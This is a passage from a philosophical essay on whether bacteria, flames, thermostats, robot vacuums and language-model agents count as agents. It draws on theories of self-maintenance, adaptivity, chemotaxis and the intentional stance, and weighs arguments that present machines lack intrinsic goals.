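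The paper formally defines an individual as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, makes at least one other possible, and would run down if cut off from the rest. This resembles closure of constraints, but it applies to processes. A flame seems to qualify, since its burning, melting and draught all depend on one another.

López-Díaz and Gershenson group the 2009 account with theories they find too permissive, arguing that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. The thermostat is an unfair example, because its parts don't deteriorate when the boiler is off and because somebody else chooses the temperature. The flame is a fairer example, at least for individuality.

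### Norms and tremors

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a living system has norms because it is precarious. The system falls apart unless certain things happen, so some conditions are good or bad for it whatever an observer thinks. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

The tremor of Parkinson's disease shows why they need this condition. A person with the disease is an individual, and her tremor starts in her own nervous system. But the tremor does not answer to any norm of hers, so it isn't something she does. If she shook a bottle of medicine with the same hand, that would be an action.

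The verdict is surely right, but it is less clear which condition the tremor fails. Barandiaran and colleagues say it meets the asymmetry condition, but they also say that an isolated mechanism inside an agent must not drive what the agent does, and a tremor seems to come from such a mechanism. Frankfurt's widening pupil is harder still, because it is useful to the person and so does seem to meet a norm. Barandiaran and colleagues leave the status of reflexes open.

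Another difficulty is that the formal definition, read literally, excludes unsuccessful actions. It requires an agent to change its interaction with its surroundings *adaptively*, meaning that the change helps to maintain some of the processes that make up the agent. A bird that flies to an empty feeder has used energy and gained nothing, but it has still acted. The definition works better if it concerns what such changes tend to achieve, though it then needs to specify how often they must succeed.

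The processes need not be metabolic, either. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for agents that sustain themselves at other levels, such as that of behavioural habits, so on their account life is sufficient but not necessary for agency.

### Responding before it is too late

An autopoietic system either keeps producing itself or ceases to exist. This gives it only one distinction between good and bad, and it cannot respond to the bad outcome once it has happened. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore added the requirement of *adaptivity*. While it is still viable, an adaptive system can distinguish changes that move it towards the limits of its viability from changes that move it away from them, and can counteract the harmful ones.

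Suppose a cell dies if its energy store falls below 20 units, and the store now holds 40. A cell that is merely robust does the same thing whether the store is rising or falling, and survives as long as the store stays above 20. An adaptive cell behaves differently when the store is falling, in a way that tends to make the store rise again. This response starts when the cell detects the harmful trend and stops once the trend has reversed.

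In *Adaptivity* (2008), Barandiaran and Moreno argue that this takes a regulatory subsystem that is partly independent of the rest of the metabolism. That makes sense, because a part that always changed in step with the metabolism could hardly correct it. The 2009 paper adds that the regulation can't come from a central controller that follows a fixed norm regardless of the agent's state.

A robot vacuum that heads for its dock when its charge drops to 20 per cent also responds to a trend before reaching a limit. The robot fails to count as adaptive only if the limit must be a point beyond which the system no longer exists, since a robot with a flat battery still exists.

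### The gliding bird and the diver

Asymmetry is the hardest of the three conditions to define, because physical interactions are mutual. When a bacterium swims, it pushes on the water and the water pushes back just as hard.

A system can act by using forces it doesn't provide, as Frankfurt's driver does when coasting downhill. A gliding bird is flying somewhere, even though the wind and gravity supply nearly all the energy and the bird only adjusts its wings a little. Treating the side that supplies the energy as the agent therefore gives the wrong answer for the bird, although it gives the right answer for a cell that pumps ions out through its membrane and for one that bursts because water has flooded in.

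Another option is to use statistics and call a system the source of changes in its surroundings if changes inside it regularly come first and help to predict them. Barandiaran and colleagues object that a person diving into the sea and a person falling off the same cliff differ physically for only a split second. After that, gravity and the air determine almost everything in both cases. Statistical measures would detect the difference only with a large number of nearly identical dives and falls.

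Their own solution is that an agent *modulates* the interaction, which means that it changes the conditions under which the interaction takes place. They write the state of the agent as *S*, the state of the environment as *E* and the conditions as *Q*:

*dS*/*dt* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

*dE*/*dt* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side's rate of change depends on both states. The third is asymmetrical, since the agent's state alone changes some of the conditions, *p*, over a limited period, *T*. The diver starts on solid ground, and a few muscle movements change *p*, which puts the diver in free fall. A person who slips falls in the same way, but did not bring the fall about in this way. The effect of the movements also depends on context, since in a field they would produce only a hop.

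Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable. For example, if the modeller treats a thermostat's boiler switch as a condition, the thermostat modulates how the room gets its heat, but if the switch is an ordinary variable, the thermostat and the room just affect each other. The equations give no reason to prefer either description.

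### Can asymmetry be measured?

In *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia (2018) object to fixing the agent's boundary first and then picking variables for it to control. They prefer to calculate the boundary at each moment and see whether it moves, using Φ, a quantity from integrated information theory. Roughly, Φ measures how much more a set of parts constrains its own past and future as a whole than the parts would if the set were cut in two at its weakest point.

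Their model has three units that can each be in one of two states: a sensor, a motor and an environment. The sensor affects the motor, the motor affects the environment, and the environment affects the sensor. An extra connection runs back from motor to sensor. When this connection is weak, the three units together have the highest Φ. When it is strong, the sensor and motor have a higher Φ on their own, but they become almost blind to the environment. At a strength of about 1.1, the lead passes back and forth between the pair and the whole. Aguilera and colleagues interpret this as an agent opening and closing its interaction with the world, and they measure it by

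*A* = ⟨|ΔΦ|⟩ − |⟨ΔΦ⟩|

where ΔΦ is the pair's Φ minus the whole's, and the angle brackets mean an average over time. If ΔΦ is always 0.2, then *A* = 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. If it alternates between 0.2 and −0.2, its average is zero and *A* = 0.2.

They also artificially evolved sensor-motor pairs that had to stay in whichever of two squares was lit, while the light changed sides at random. When the task was not trivial, the successful pairs were close to a similar transition. This is suggestive, but none of the units produces or repairs anything, so a high value of *A* can't establish agency in the strong sense. The modeller still decides what the units are, and the calculation grows so quickly with their number that nobody could do it for a whole bacterium.

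With real bacteria, an experimenter can instead disable the part that is supposed to do the modulating and see what changes. Chemotaxis, the movement of cells towards or away from chemicals, is the easiest example to explain.

### Run and tumble

*E. coli* has several long flagella, each turned by a motor at its base. When the motors turn counter-clockwise, the flagella form a bundle and the cell *runs*, swimming fairly straight at 20 to 30 micrometres a second. When motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell *tumbles* for about a tenth of a second, ending up pointing in a roughly random direction. The cell can only change how long it runs before it tumbles again, so it can't steer towards food.

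A bacterium about 2 micrometres long would have trouble detecting a difference in concentration between its two ends, so it compares concentrations over time. It does this in three steps:

1. Receptors in the membrane control an enzyme that produces CheY-P, the signalling protein that makes the motors turn clockwise. When an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate binds to the receptors, the enzyme slows down, CheY-P falls and the run lasts longer.
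2. Over the next few seconds, another enzyme attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which gradually restores the production of CheY-P.
3. If the concentration stops rising, tumbling returns to its usual rate. If it keeps rising, the methyl groups lag behind and the run continues.

The methyl groups therefore act as a short memory. They reflect the concentration a few seconds ago, while attractant binding reflects the current concentration, and the rate of tumbling depends on the difference between the two.

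A small difference in the length of its runs can move the cell towards food. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres a second along a narrow channel, and its runs last 1.5 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it. In one run each way, it swims 30 micrometres forwards and 20 back. The two runs and two tumbles take 2.7 seconds, so the cell gains nearly 4 micrometres a second on average. It never registers its position. Barandiaran and colleagues say that the gradient in space is irrelevant from the bacterium's point of view, since all it has is one intensity that changes over time.

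Bacteria without the gene for CheY can't tumble normally and keep swimming however the concentration of food changes. Comparing them with normal cells in the same gradient shows how much of the movement towards food depends on the cell's own regulation. This comparison is a workable measure of asymmetry, but only when biologists already know which part to remove.

### Does the bacterium follow its food or its receptors?

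In 1969, the American biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food and ignores others that it can. Some mutants could still digest a chemical they no longer swam towards. He concluded that the bacteria respond to what binds to their receptors, regardless of its effect on their metabolism. This poses a difficulty for the normativity condition, because if a useless chemical attracts the cell as well as a nourishing one does, the cell's swimming seems to follow a setting supplied by evolution, much as a thermostat follows the setting on its dial.

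Later work complicated this picture. The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* is not attracted to chemicals that resemble food but that it can't metabolise. If experimenters block the metabolism of one attractant, the cells stop swimming towards it but still swim towards the others. Even in *E. coli*, swimming towards oxygen depends on the cell's ability to use it. Other researchers found that *E. coli* swims towards glycerol, one of the foods Adler thought it ignored.

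Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, asked whether a metabolism could direct movement without receptors. Each simulated bacterium contains a catalyst that uses two resources, one for material and one for energy, to make more of itself. The catalyst also decays, so its level falls when resources are short. Metabolism affects movement only through the chance of tumbling, which rises in proportion to the amount of catalyst.

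They spread 100 of these bacteria evenly over a square with food concentrated in one place. Cells with little catalyst kept running and wandered at random. Those that came to a rich area produced more catalyst, tumbled almost constantly and so stayed roughly where they were. Over time the bacteria gathered around the food, and further experiments varied what they found there:

| What changed | What the simulated bacteria did |
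|---|---|
| A second food was available everywhere | They no longer gathered around the first |
| There were two foods in different corners, and an added chemical blocked the use of one | They left that food and still gathered around the other |
| A poison appeared in one area | They moved away from it |
| A food was usable only with a compound found elsewhere | It attracted only cells that had already picked up the compound |
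| Two resources and a poison each varied across the square | They gathered where the combination suited their metabolism best |

The poison result is the most useful for understanding normativity. The bacteria had no receptor for the poison, but they avoided it because it reduced their catalyst and made them run. Such a cell could respond suitably to a substance none of its ancestors had encountered. Real bacteria may have a similar mechanism. Fumarate, a product of ordinary metabolism, acts directly on the flagellar motor and makes tumbling more likely, though as of 2010 nobody had tested whether it guides the cells' movement.

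Egbert and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and acknowledge that a simpler reaction, without self-producing catalysts, would have given much of the same behaviour. Movement also consumes nothing in the model, so a cell with almost no catalyst can still swim at full speed. Robots that slowed down as their solar panels received more light would gather in bright places in much the same way. The simulation therefore shows how a system's internal condition can steer it, but not that the system must be self-producing.

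Responding to metabolism alone doesn't always work either. Using a later model in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Egbert (2013) found that cells that responded only to their metabolism failed to prolong their survival in some situations, and cells that responded only to their environment failed in others. A simple switch between the two responses was enough to combine them. Experiments suggest that *E. coli* uses both, so its swimming isn't just a fixed response to its receptors.

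### Larger bodies and longer views

Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) argue in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems* that in the simplest organisms, building oneself and acting on the environment are the same organisation described in two ways. The two begin to separate in larger organisms that depend on movement. Size may matter partly because diffusion is slow over longer distances. A small molecule crosses a bacterium in a few milliseconds but takes about a day to diffuse one centimetre, so a body the size of a mouse can't coordinate its legs by diffusion. Animals use nervous systems for this, because electrical signals travel much faster.

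A nervous system can operate somewhat independently of metabolism. A mouse, for example, can turn its head without first changing how it digests food. But Moreno and Etxeberria stress that the nervous system still depends on metabolism to build and feed its neurons. A robot's controller operates like a nervous system, but no metabolism makes or repairs it. Moreno and Etxeberria leave open for engineers whether anyone could build an organisation like the natural one, and whether agency could rest on different principles.

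López-Díaz and Gershenson require an agent to anticipate, which is a higher standard even for living things. They call a system that only tends to keep itself viable goal-directed, but not yet an agent. *E. coli* has a modest claim to meet this standard, since prolonging a run while the food concentration rises helps only if there is more food ahead. The bacteria in the 2010 simulation have a weaker claim because they respond to the current state of their metabolism.

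Some thermostats also anticipate. They record how long a house takes to warm up and start the boiler early enough to reach the chosen temperature by breakfast. López-Díaz and Gershenson require anticipation to arise from the system's own organisation, which allows them to exclude these thermostats. Anticipation therefore adds little to self-maintenance as a way of separating organisms from machines. It is more useful for separating some living processes from others, such as chemotaxis from the passive flow of water through a membrane.

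### Scoring the seven cases

The 2009 conditions are not fully independent, because individuality and normativity both come from the same part of the formal definition, the self-sustaining network. A machine without such a network therefore fails both. Only asymmetry depends on what a machine does, and machines meet that condition fairly well. "Partly" in the table means that the answer depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

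| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Partly: its processes sustain one another, but it does not make its wick | No: it doesn't alter how it draws on wax and air | No: nothing in it corrects for a shortage of wax |
| Hurricane | Partly: rising air and condensing vapour sustain each other, but it has no boundary that it builds | No: the surrounding winds largely steer it | No: it does nothing to correct a loss of heat |
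| Thermostat | No: its parts last without its activity | Partly: it switches the boiler, which may count as a condition or a variable | No: the user sets the temperature |
| Bacterium | Yes: it makes its membrane and enzymes | Yes: it controls when it runs and tumbles | Yes: its swimming helps to feed it, and can fail |
| Virus | No: a host cell makes its parts | Partly: it drifts passively outside a cell but redirects the host's processes inside one | No: the particle does not regulate anything to preserve itself |
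| Self-charging robot vacuum | No: it makes none of its parts, and they last when it is off | Yes: it changes course and decides when to dock | No: designers chose the charge at which it docks, and running flat does not destroy it |
| Language-model agent | No: developers decide which model, memory and tools belong to it | Yes: its choice of tool changes what it reads next | No: its training and the user's task supply the standard |

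## The argument that machines are not agents, premise by premise

Of the seven cases, only the bacterium fully met the three conditions of agency. The case against machine agency generalises from this result. It has three premises:

1. An agent in the strong sense has intrinsic goals, which belong to it because of how it is organised.
2. Only a system whose existence depends on its own activity has intrinsic goals.
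3. Present machines do not keep themselves in existence by their own activity, because people build, power and repair them.

Therefore, present machines are not agents in the strong sense.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. But it covers only present machines. To show that no machine could ever be an agent, one needs something more:

4. Software is separable from its hardware, so it cannot produce the hardware it runs on.

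Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, since an agent in the strong sense acts for goals of its own. But it doesn't require every goal to start with the agent. Jaeger quotes an encyclopaedia's definition of a software agent as a program that acts "on behalf of an individual or an organization", and concludes that any action really comes from the people. But a lawyer acts on behalf of a client and is still an agent. If the program is different, it must be because the lawyer also has goals of her own, such as earning a living, and the program has none, which Premise 2 is meant to explain.

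Premise 3 has to be read as a claim about how much a system does to maintain itself, not about whether others help it. Parents make a baby and feed it, and a surgeon may repair it, yet nobody concludes that the baby is a machine. The baby also digests its milk and builds its own muscles, whereas a server contributes almost nothing to renewing its own parts.

### Who defends which premise

Jaeger defends all four premises but relies most on the second. He argues that a cell's first goal is to go on existing, and that nobody gave it that goal. It has to keep doing physical work or it will fall apart. An algorithm spends no energy on persisting, and people can store, erase and reload it without affecting how it performs. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) derive from this the minimal norm that an organism should do whatever keeps it alive. They think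 motivation ultimately comes from being fragile and mortal, so engineers can give a machine only an imitation of it.

Nave reaches premise 2 by criticising a rival theory, Karl Friston's free energy principle, which explains living things as systems that last by avoiding surprising states. She objects that a pendulum also returns to its usual state after a disturbance. If a theory bases goals on stability, it therefore implies either that pendulums have goals or that all talk of goals is only a convenient way of speaking. The control centre of Britain's grid holds the network at 400 kilovolts, and Nave thinks people call this a goal only because it happens reliably and they want it to. In her view, a system has its own existence as a goal only if it has closure of constraints.

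This is a good argument against stability as a criterion, but a weaker argument for closure. Closure guarantees that a system's activity *results* in its continued existence. Calling that result a goal is a further step, and Nave accepts that her argument probably won't persuade people who think there is nothing in the world but atoms.

Soto and Sonnenschein base their argument on materials and history. A hammer can be made of various materials, but they hold that an organism's functions are inseparable from its particular proteins, DNA and membranes. They suggest that agency is also inseparable from its natural material. This goes further than premise 4, because a machine that built all its own hardware would still not be an agent if it were made of the wrong material. But the inference is weak, since aeroplanes fly without feathers even though birds can't. Soto and Sonnenschein also ask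 who would judge whether an AI's action had succeeded, the AI or its creator. That question bears on premise 2, since a system with intrinsic goals would supply its own standard of success.

Noble and Noble (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, propose instead that an agent must harness chance. Their model is the immune system. When a new microbe invades, certain immune cells mutate a small region of their antibody genes at about a million times the usual rate, and the cells whose antibodies fit the microbe best multiply. Noble and Noble think organisms choose in a similar way. Chance supplies the options and the organism keeps one that suits the problem, so the choice is neither fixed in advance nor merely random. They don't think adding random numbers to a program would be enough, because programmers would have put the randomness there.

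Harnessing chance separates organisms from machines less cleanly than Noble and Noble suggest. For decades, programmers have used evolutionary algorithms, which vary possible solutions at random and keep the ones that work best. One could reply that the programmers decide what counts as working, but then the difference is whose goal chance is used to achieve, which is the subject of premise 2. Noble and Noble therefore support the conclusion about present machines without giving a reason independent of premise 2.

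None of these authors quite says that an artificial agent is impossible. Soto and Sonnenschein call it unlikely. Jaeger calls it extremely unlikely with present kinds of computing, and expects that any artificial general intelligence would come out of a biological laboratory. Noble and Noble think a machine might become an agent if it used chance at every scale, as living things do, though the distinction between living and artificial would then disappear.

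### Goals that work against survival

A honeybee usually dies when it stings a mammal. If an organism's basic goal is to stay alive, this looks like a counterexample to premise 2. Jaeger writes in a footnote that most organisms that sacrifice themselves do so for the benefit of offspring, relatives or other members of their species. He treats human suicide as a curious exception and says that overcoming the instinct to survive takes considerable effort.

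The explanation is good biology, but it is a problem for premise 2. If the bee stings for the sake of the hive, its goal comes from natural selection among its ancestors and doesn't depend on what keeps this particular bee alive.

A person on hunger strike for a political cause is a harder case, because the goal seems clearly hers. Premise 2 can accommodate her, since it restricts which systems can have goals but not what those goals are. Her existence depends on her own activity, which is why refusing to eat endangers her. But it is then unclear how maintaining her body makes a political goal hers. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) gives milder examples, such as writing a book or voting, which do not directly serve the body's upkeep. Tomczyk finds it more accurate to attribute these to the person, as a higher-level system of mental processes. If a goal belongs to someone because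 of her reasons and commitments, a system with reasons and commitments but no metabolism might have goals as well.

Defenders of premise 2 can answer that nothing matters to a being with nothing to lose. But people can lose many things besides their lives. Suppose a novelist became unable to die and no longer needed food or sleep. She would presumably still want to finish her novel, and would be upset if the manuscript burned. Defenders could reply that she formed her goals while she was mortal, but then a being can have goals without *currently* depending on its own activity, and premise 2 needs rewording.

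These cases show that upkeep alone can't explain why particular goals belong to particular agents, at least in people. They don't show that anything has ever acquired goals without first being precarious, and Jaeger would point out that all the clear examples of agents are organisms.

### Ventilators and parasites

Many organisms rely on others for things that their relatives do for themselves. The table compares a hospital patient with three cases from inside the cell.

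| Case | What others supply | What its own activity still renews |
|---|---|---|
| Person on a ventilator | Movement of air into the lungs | The proteins and membranes of her cells |
| Typhus bacterium, which grows only inside other cells | Amino acids and some of its ATP | Its own proteins and membrane |
| Mitochondrion, the part of a cell that makes most of its ATP | More than 1,000 kinds of protein | 13 kinds of protein, in humans |
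| Virus particle | Ribosomes, energy and materials for making new particles | Nothing |

The case of the person on the ventilator is consistent with premise 2. The machine moves air, but her blood still carries the oxygen and her cells still use it to rebuild themselves. Her existence depends on both her own activity and the machine, just as everyone's also depends on plants. The typhus bacterium counts as maintaining itself too, because it builds its own proteins from the materials it takes from its host. The virus particle does not count, since it renews nothing.

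The mitochondrion is a harder case. It descends from a free-living bacterium that began living inside another cell about two billion years ago or somewhat later, and most of its genes have since been lost or have moved to the cell's nucleus. Biologists normally regard it as part of the cell. If the bacterium was an agent and the mitochondrion isn't, agency was lost at some point in between, and premise 2 does not determine when. This is a minor fault, since many useful distinctions have vague boundaries.

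Treating agency as proportional to self-maintenance would be a serious mistake, because it would make a patient who needs a ventilator, dialysis and a feeding tube less of an agent than a healthy person, which is plainly false. After a stroke left him almost completely paralysed, the French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking one eye. The great deal his nurses did to keep him alive did not make the book any less his own doing.

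Premise 2 therefore sets only a threshold. A system needs some self-maintenance to be an agent at all, but how much of an agent it is depends on other abilities, such as what it can perceive, remember and plan. Critics will ask why these abilities could not be enough on their own.

### A copy without a past

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and turning it, by coincidence, into an exact physical copy of him. We can imagine the same accident producing a copy of *E. coli*. The copy would swim towards sugar, replace its worn enzymes and divide in two, but it would have no parent and no evolutionary history.

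Under premise 2, the copy is an agent from its first moment, because its own activity keeps it going. Soto and Sonnenschein seem committed to denying this. They list historicity among the characteristics of systems with biological agency, meaning that organisms come from earlier organisms, while flames appear spontaneously. But when the copy divides, its daughters will have come from an earlier cell. Since all three cells work in the same way, it would be strange if the daughters were agents and the cell that produced them was not.

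The first cells on Earth had no cells for ancestors either, so the problem remains even though a biologist could reasonably reply that no such accident will ever happen and that a theory of real organisms need not cover it. Laboratories are also trying to assemble living cells from purified molecules. A cell made this way would have no parents, but if it fed and repaired itself, it would be hard to say what it lacked.

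History is still important for explaining how agents came to exist. So many molecules were very unlikely to fall into a working arrangement by chance, and reproduction and selection explain how the arrangement arose anyway. But how something arose is not automatically part of what it is. If the copy is an agent, the fact that people built a machine is no reason to deny that it is an agent too, and premise 3 has to rest entirely on how machines stay in existence now.

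### Redrawing the boundary

Premise 3 also assumes that we know what counts as part of the machine. A data centre can't build and repair its own parts unless we include the factories, power stations and staff.

Tomczyk defends a version of this move, drawing on a suggestion by Fred Cummins about the kitten that its mother keeps warm. If we treat the cat family as one system, the mother's movements start inside it, and Cummins sees no reason to deny that the family is an agent. Tomczyk argues similarly that a person using a computer can form a single agent with it. The combined system is not itself alive, since only the person is, so she concludes that an agent need not be alive.

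Her conclusion does not really conflict with premise 2. She herself says that the combined system meets the conditions of agency because of its living part, and that it does not matter where in the system the initiative lies. But where it lies matters a good deal if we want to know about the computer. By the same reasoning, the man in Aristotle's example who moves a stone with a stick forms an agent together with the stick, and we learn nothing new about the stick from this.

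A machine inside a larger self-maintaining system is at best like an organ. A heart helps keep the body alive, and the body renews the heart. Some machines have a comparable place in human society. The computers that control a city's water supply help keep people alive, including the people who repair the computers. A robot vacuum has a much weaker claim to such a place, since its owners do not need it to stay alive.

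But people are also parts of society, and they are still agents. A farmer depends on doctors and mechanics, and they depend on her, so independence from the larger system can't be what distinguishes her from an organ. A more plausible difference is that she has a closed organisation of her own within that system, in which thousands of constraints in her body renew one another.

We can turn this into a test by finding the smallest closed set of constraints that a part belongs to. For an enzyme in a bacterium, that set is the bacterium, while for a processor it includes factories, mines and many people. The test is imperfect, because the smallest closed set for an enzyme in the farmer's liver may be a single liver cell, and we then have to allow agents inside agents. But defenders of premise 3 can use it to answer the charge that they draw the boundary wherever it suits them. At present, any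 boundary wide enough to make the machine self-maintaining also includes the people who maintain it.

### Can software build its own hardware?

The argument so far is about machines as they are, but premise 4 would make the conclusion permanent. Jaeger's case for it starts from the universal Turing machine, the mathematical model on which computers are based. A reading head moves along a tape of symbols and follows instructions, which can themselves be on the tape. The head is the hardware and the tape the software. Engineers keep hardware and software as separate as possible so that the same computer can run any program.

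Cells lack this separation, according to Jaeger. The DNA corresponds to the tape and the enzymes that read it correspond to the head, but the cell makes those enzymes by reading the DNA. The new enzymes must also fold into shape, which depends on conditions that the whole cell maintains and that the DNA doesn't encode. A program, by contrast, can affect the physical world only through its users or motors and other devices that somebody has attached to the computer.

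This is a real difference between a cell and a laptop, but premise 4 conflates the claim that software can run on different hardware with the claim that it can't produce hardware. The first doesn't imply the second. A program that controlled a chip factory could direct the manufacture of the chips for its next computer, even if someone could easily copy it to another machine.

A cell's DNA is separable in the same sense. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute chemically synthesised a bacterial genome of about a million letters from a sequence stored in a computer, then transplanted it into a cell of a related species. The cell read the new genome, and its descendants had the proteins that the genome specified. The genome needed a working cell to read it, just as a program needs a computer. But nobody would deny that the resulting bacteria were agents just because their genome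 had once been a computer file.

Premise 4 might show that no *program* is an agent, but it doesn't show that no machine could be. If a computer and its robots could mine, refine and assemble everything they needed, the candidate for agency would be the whole installation. The program would be one of its parts, as a genome is part of an organism, and a genome by itself isn't an agent either.

Jaeger partly anticipates this. He accepts that a system could overcome the limitation if it generated its own hardware according to its own goals. He thinks this would take a new kind of computing architecture and much more adaptable materials than engineers have, and he doubts that anyone will manage it soon, if ever. These claims about engineering may turn out to be right, but they show only that a self-producing machine would be difficult to build, which is a much weaker claim than premise 4.

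### Patterns that repair themselves in a simulation

Perhaps software doesn't need to build hardware, because a pattern inside a computer could maintain itself. Jaeger agrees that programs can reproduce the dynamics of self-production, and that researchers have long known this from cellular automata, which are grids of squares that change according to fixed rules.

The best known is the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway devised around 1970. Every square is either live or dead. At each step, a live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead square becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. Under these rules, a pattern of five live squares called the glider changes shape and then returns to its original shape after four steps, one square further along a diagonal. After eight steps, it occupies none of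 the squares it started on.

Conway's group noticed the glider while following other patterns; nobody had written it into the rules. Any one of its squares would die at the next step without its neighbours, so within the grid the glider is precarious and renews itself. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer has used it as a toy model of autopoiesis. It is a poor candidate for an agent, though, because a single extra live square in its path will often destroy it and, like the flame, it has no means of correcting the damage.

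Neural cellular automata can repair themselves, which the glider can't do. In a 2020 version by Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues, each square holds sixteen numbers, and every square uses the same small neural network to update them based on its own numbers and its neighbors'. The researchers trained the network to grow a picture of a lizard from a single square. After they also damaged the picture during training, the automaton could regrow erased parts. But unlike the glider, the lizard is judged by a standard set from outside. The researchers chose the picture, and a pattern that grew back as a shapeless blob would have failed only by their standard.

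Better simulations could combine the two. The usual reply is that a simulated metabolism does no physical work, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Following the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee, Jaeger describes simulation as almost "physics-free", because a program runs the same way whatever the physical details of the computer. When a simulated cell takes in simulated sugar, the computer gets no extra electricity and its transistors last no longer.

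The reply is right about the electricity but slightly overstates the case. The glider exists physically as a pattern of charges in a memory chip, and these charges affect which transistors switch next. The simulated cell does depend on a computer that it does nothing to maintain, but a real cell depends on the sun in the same way.

Self-maintenance is better described as relative to a set of conditions. A simulated cell might preserve itself under the rules of its grid as well as any bacterium does in its own environment. But it preserves nothing in the room where the computer stands, and a technician who pauses the program for a year can restart it exactly where it stopped. Premise 2 does not specify which conditions count. If the grid's conditions count, a simulated creature could have goals, but only about things in the grid.

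This would not help much in arguing that present language-model agents can act. They operate on files and mail accounts in the ordinary world, and the text they work from doesn't decay between steps, so they lack even the glider's simulated precariousness.

### Does agency explain anything?

The argument contrasts machines with organisms, so it also fails if organisms are not agents. In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), DiFrisco and Gawne argue that current biology does not support the idea that every organism has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither its mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They also argue that the idea is theoretically unsound.

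The swimming of *E. coli* illustrates their point. The signalling protein CheY-P and the methyl groups on the receptors explain how the cell moves towards food. Natural selection explains why it has this machinery, since ancestors that found more food left more descendants. Adding that the cell swims to the food *because it is an agent* gives biologists nothing more to test. DiFrisco and Gawne also find the explanation circular. If agency is the capacity to act in ways that promote one's goals, saying that an organism promoted its goals because of its agency explains very little.

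In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, DiFrisco adds that the word "agency" gets its meaning from how people talk about one another's intentions, beliefs and deliberation. He thinks applying it to simple organisms suggests mental processes they don't have. He regards talk of an organism's decisions as shorthand for a mechanism.

Philip Ball replied in *A response to ‘Biological agency’* that the two critics had "tilted at a broad target". He agrees that putting agency beyond the reach of mechanism and selection would be a bold claim, and that the standard of proof should be high. A survey for the John Templeton Foundation (2023) more modestly proposes treating agency as a real biological phenomenon like immunity or metabolism. Immunologists can explain immunity in terms of cells and antibodies without concluding that it doesn't exist. If agency is like this, it is something for biologists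 to explain, and DiFrisco and Gawne's objection to using it *as* an explanation does not apply.

The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, told Quanta that they had misunderstood it. On her account, agency consists of the physical outcomes of natural processes and involves no conscious desire. She and two colleagues define it as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence by regulating its structures and activities in response to conditions. Biologists can test for this capacity, for example by comparing normal bacteria with those that lack the gene for CheY. The philosopher Samir Okasha has a different doubt. He thinks agency often seems to be "no more than a fancy synonym" for plasticity, the ability of organisms to respond differently in different circumstances, which biologists have long known about.

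Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, requires a scientifically respectable account of agency to establish its causal location and its explanatory indispensability. The comparison with immunity helps with the first requirement, because it places agency among ordinary biological processes. The second is harder to satisfy. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, note that goal-based explanations can be shorter than algorithmic ones and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, though they risk leaving things out. This makes them useful but not indispensable, and they are useful for machines in the same way. A chess player can predict a program much more easily by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by tracing its calculations.

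Quanta's essay is sympathetic to agency but concedes that biologists do not yet have a theory of it that could support a research programme. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell and his colleague Henry Potter want to develop one, and Potter would start by finding ways to measure different dimensions of agency. Mitchell also warns against definitions that sort everything into agents and non-agents, which is what the argument about machines is meant to do.

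DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism weakens premise 2 most. DiFrisco thinks that an organism's goals are the aspects of fitness that its behaviour evolved to serve. If so, they come from natural selection, and self-maintenance is only one of the things that selection favours. Machines would still not count as agents, and bacteria would not either, though human beings and perhaps some other animals would.

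DiFrisco makes an exception for "cognitive subjects that can report on their own mental states". Language models readily produce sentences about their own states, but people disagree about whether the models have any mental states to report. By this standard, whether a language-model agent has goals would depend on whether it has mental states and can report on them, not on who supplies the electricity or replaces the disks.

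## Accounts of agency that do not require self-maintenance

Most philosophers and engineers who define agents don't mention self-maintenance. They ask whether attributing goals to a system helps predict what it does, whether it learns, or whether it would behave differently if its actions had different results. A machine could meet all these conditions while technicians maintained its hardware. If meeting them were enough to give it goals of its own, the premise that only self-maintaining systems have such goals would be false. But some of these definitions may describe something weaker than agency in the strong sense, in which case a machine that satisfies them is not a counterexample.

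### Predicting a system by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we would predict a robot vacuum's movements by calculating its currents and the friction on its wheels. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its makers intended, so we expect it to go to its dock when its charge is low. From the intentional stance, we suppose that it *wants* to recharge and *believes* that the dock is behind the sofa, and we expect it to do whatever makes sense given that desire and belief. Dennett held that a system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably.

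This account excludes anything whose behavior we can predict at least as well without mentioning goals. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but as Dennett pointed out, we could predict that it will stay there without mentioning any desire. The candle flame and the hurricane fail for the same reason, since physics predicts them better than talk of goals does. A thermostat barely qualifies. The language-model agent qualifies easily, because nobody can predict it by working through billions of weights by hand, but a user who knows that it is looking for a cheap flight can guess that it will compare prices.

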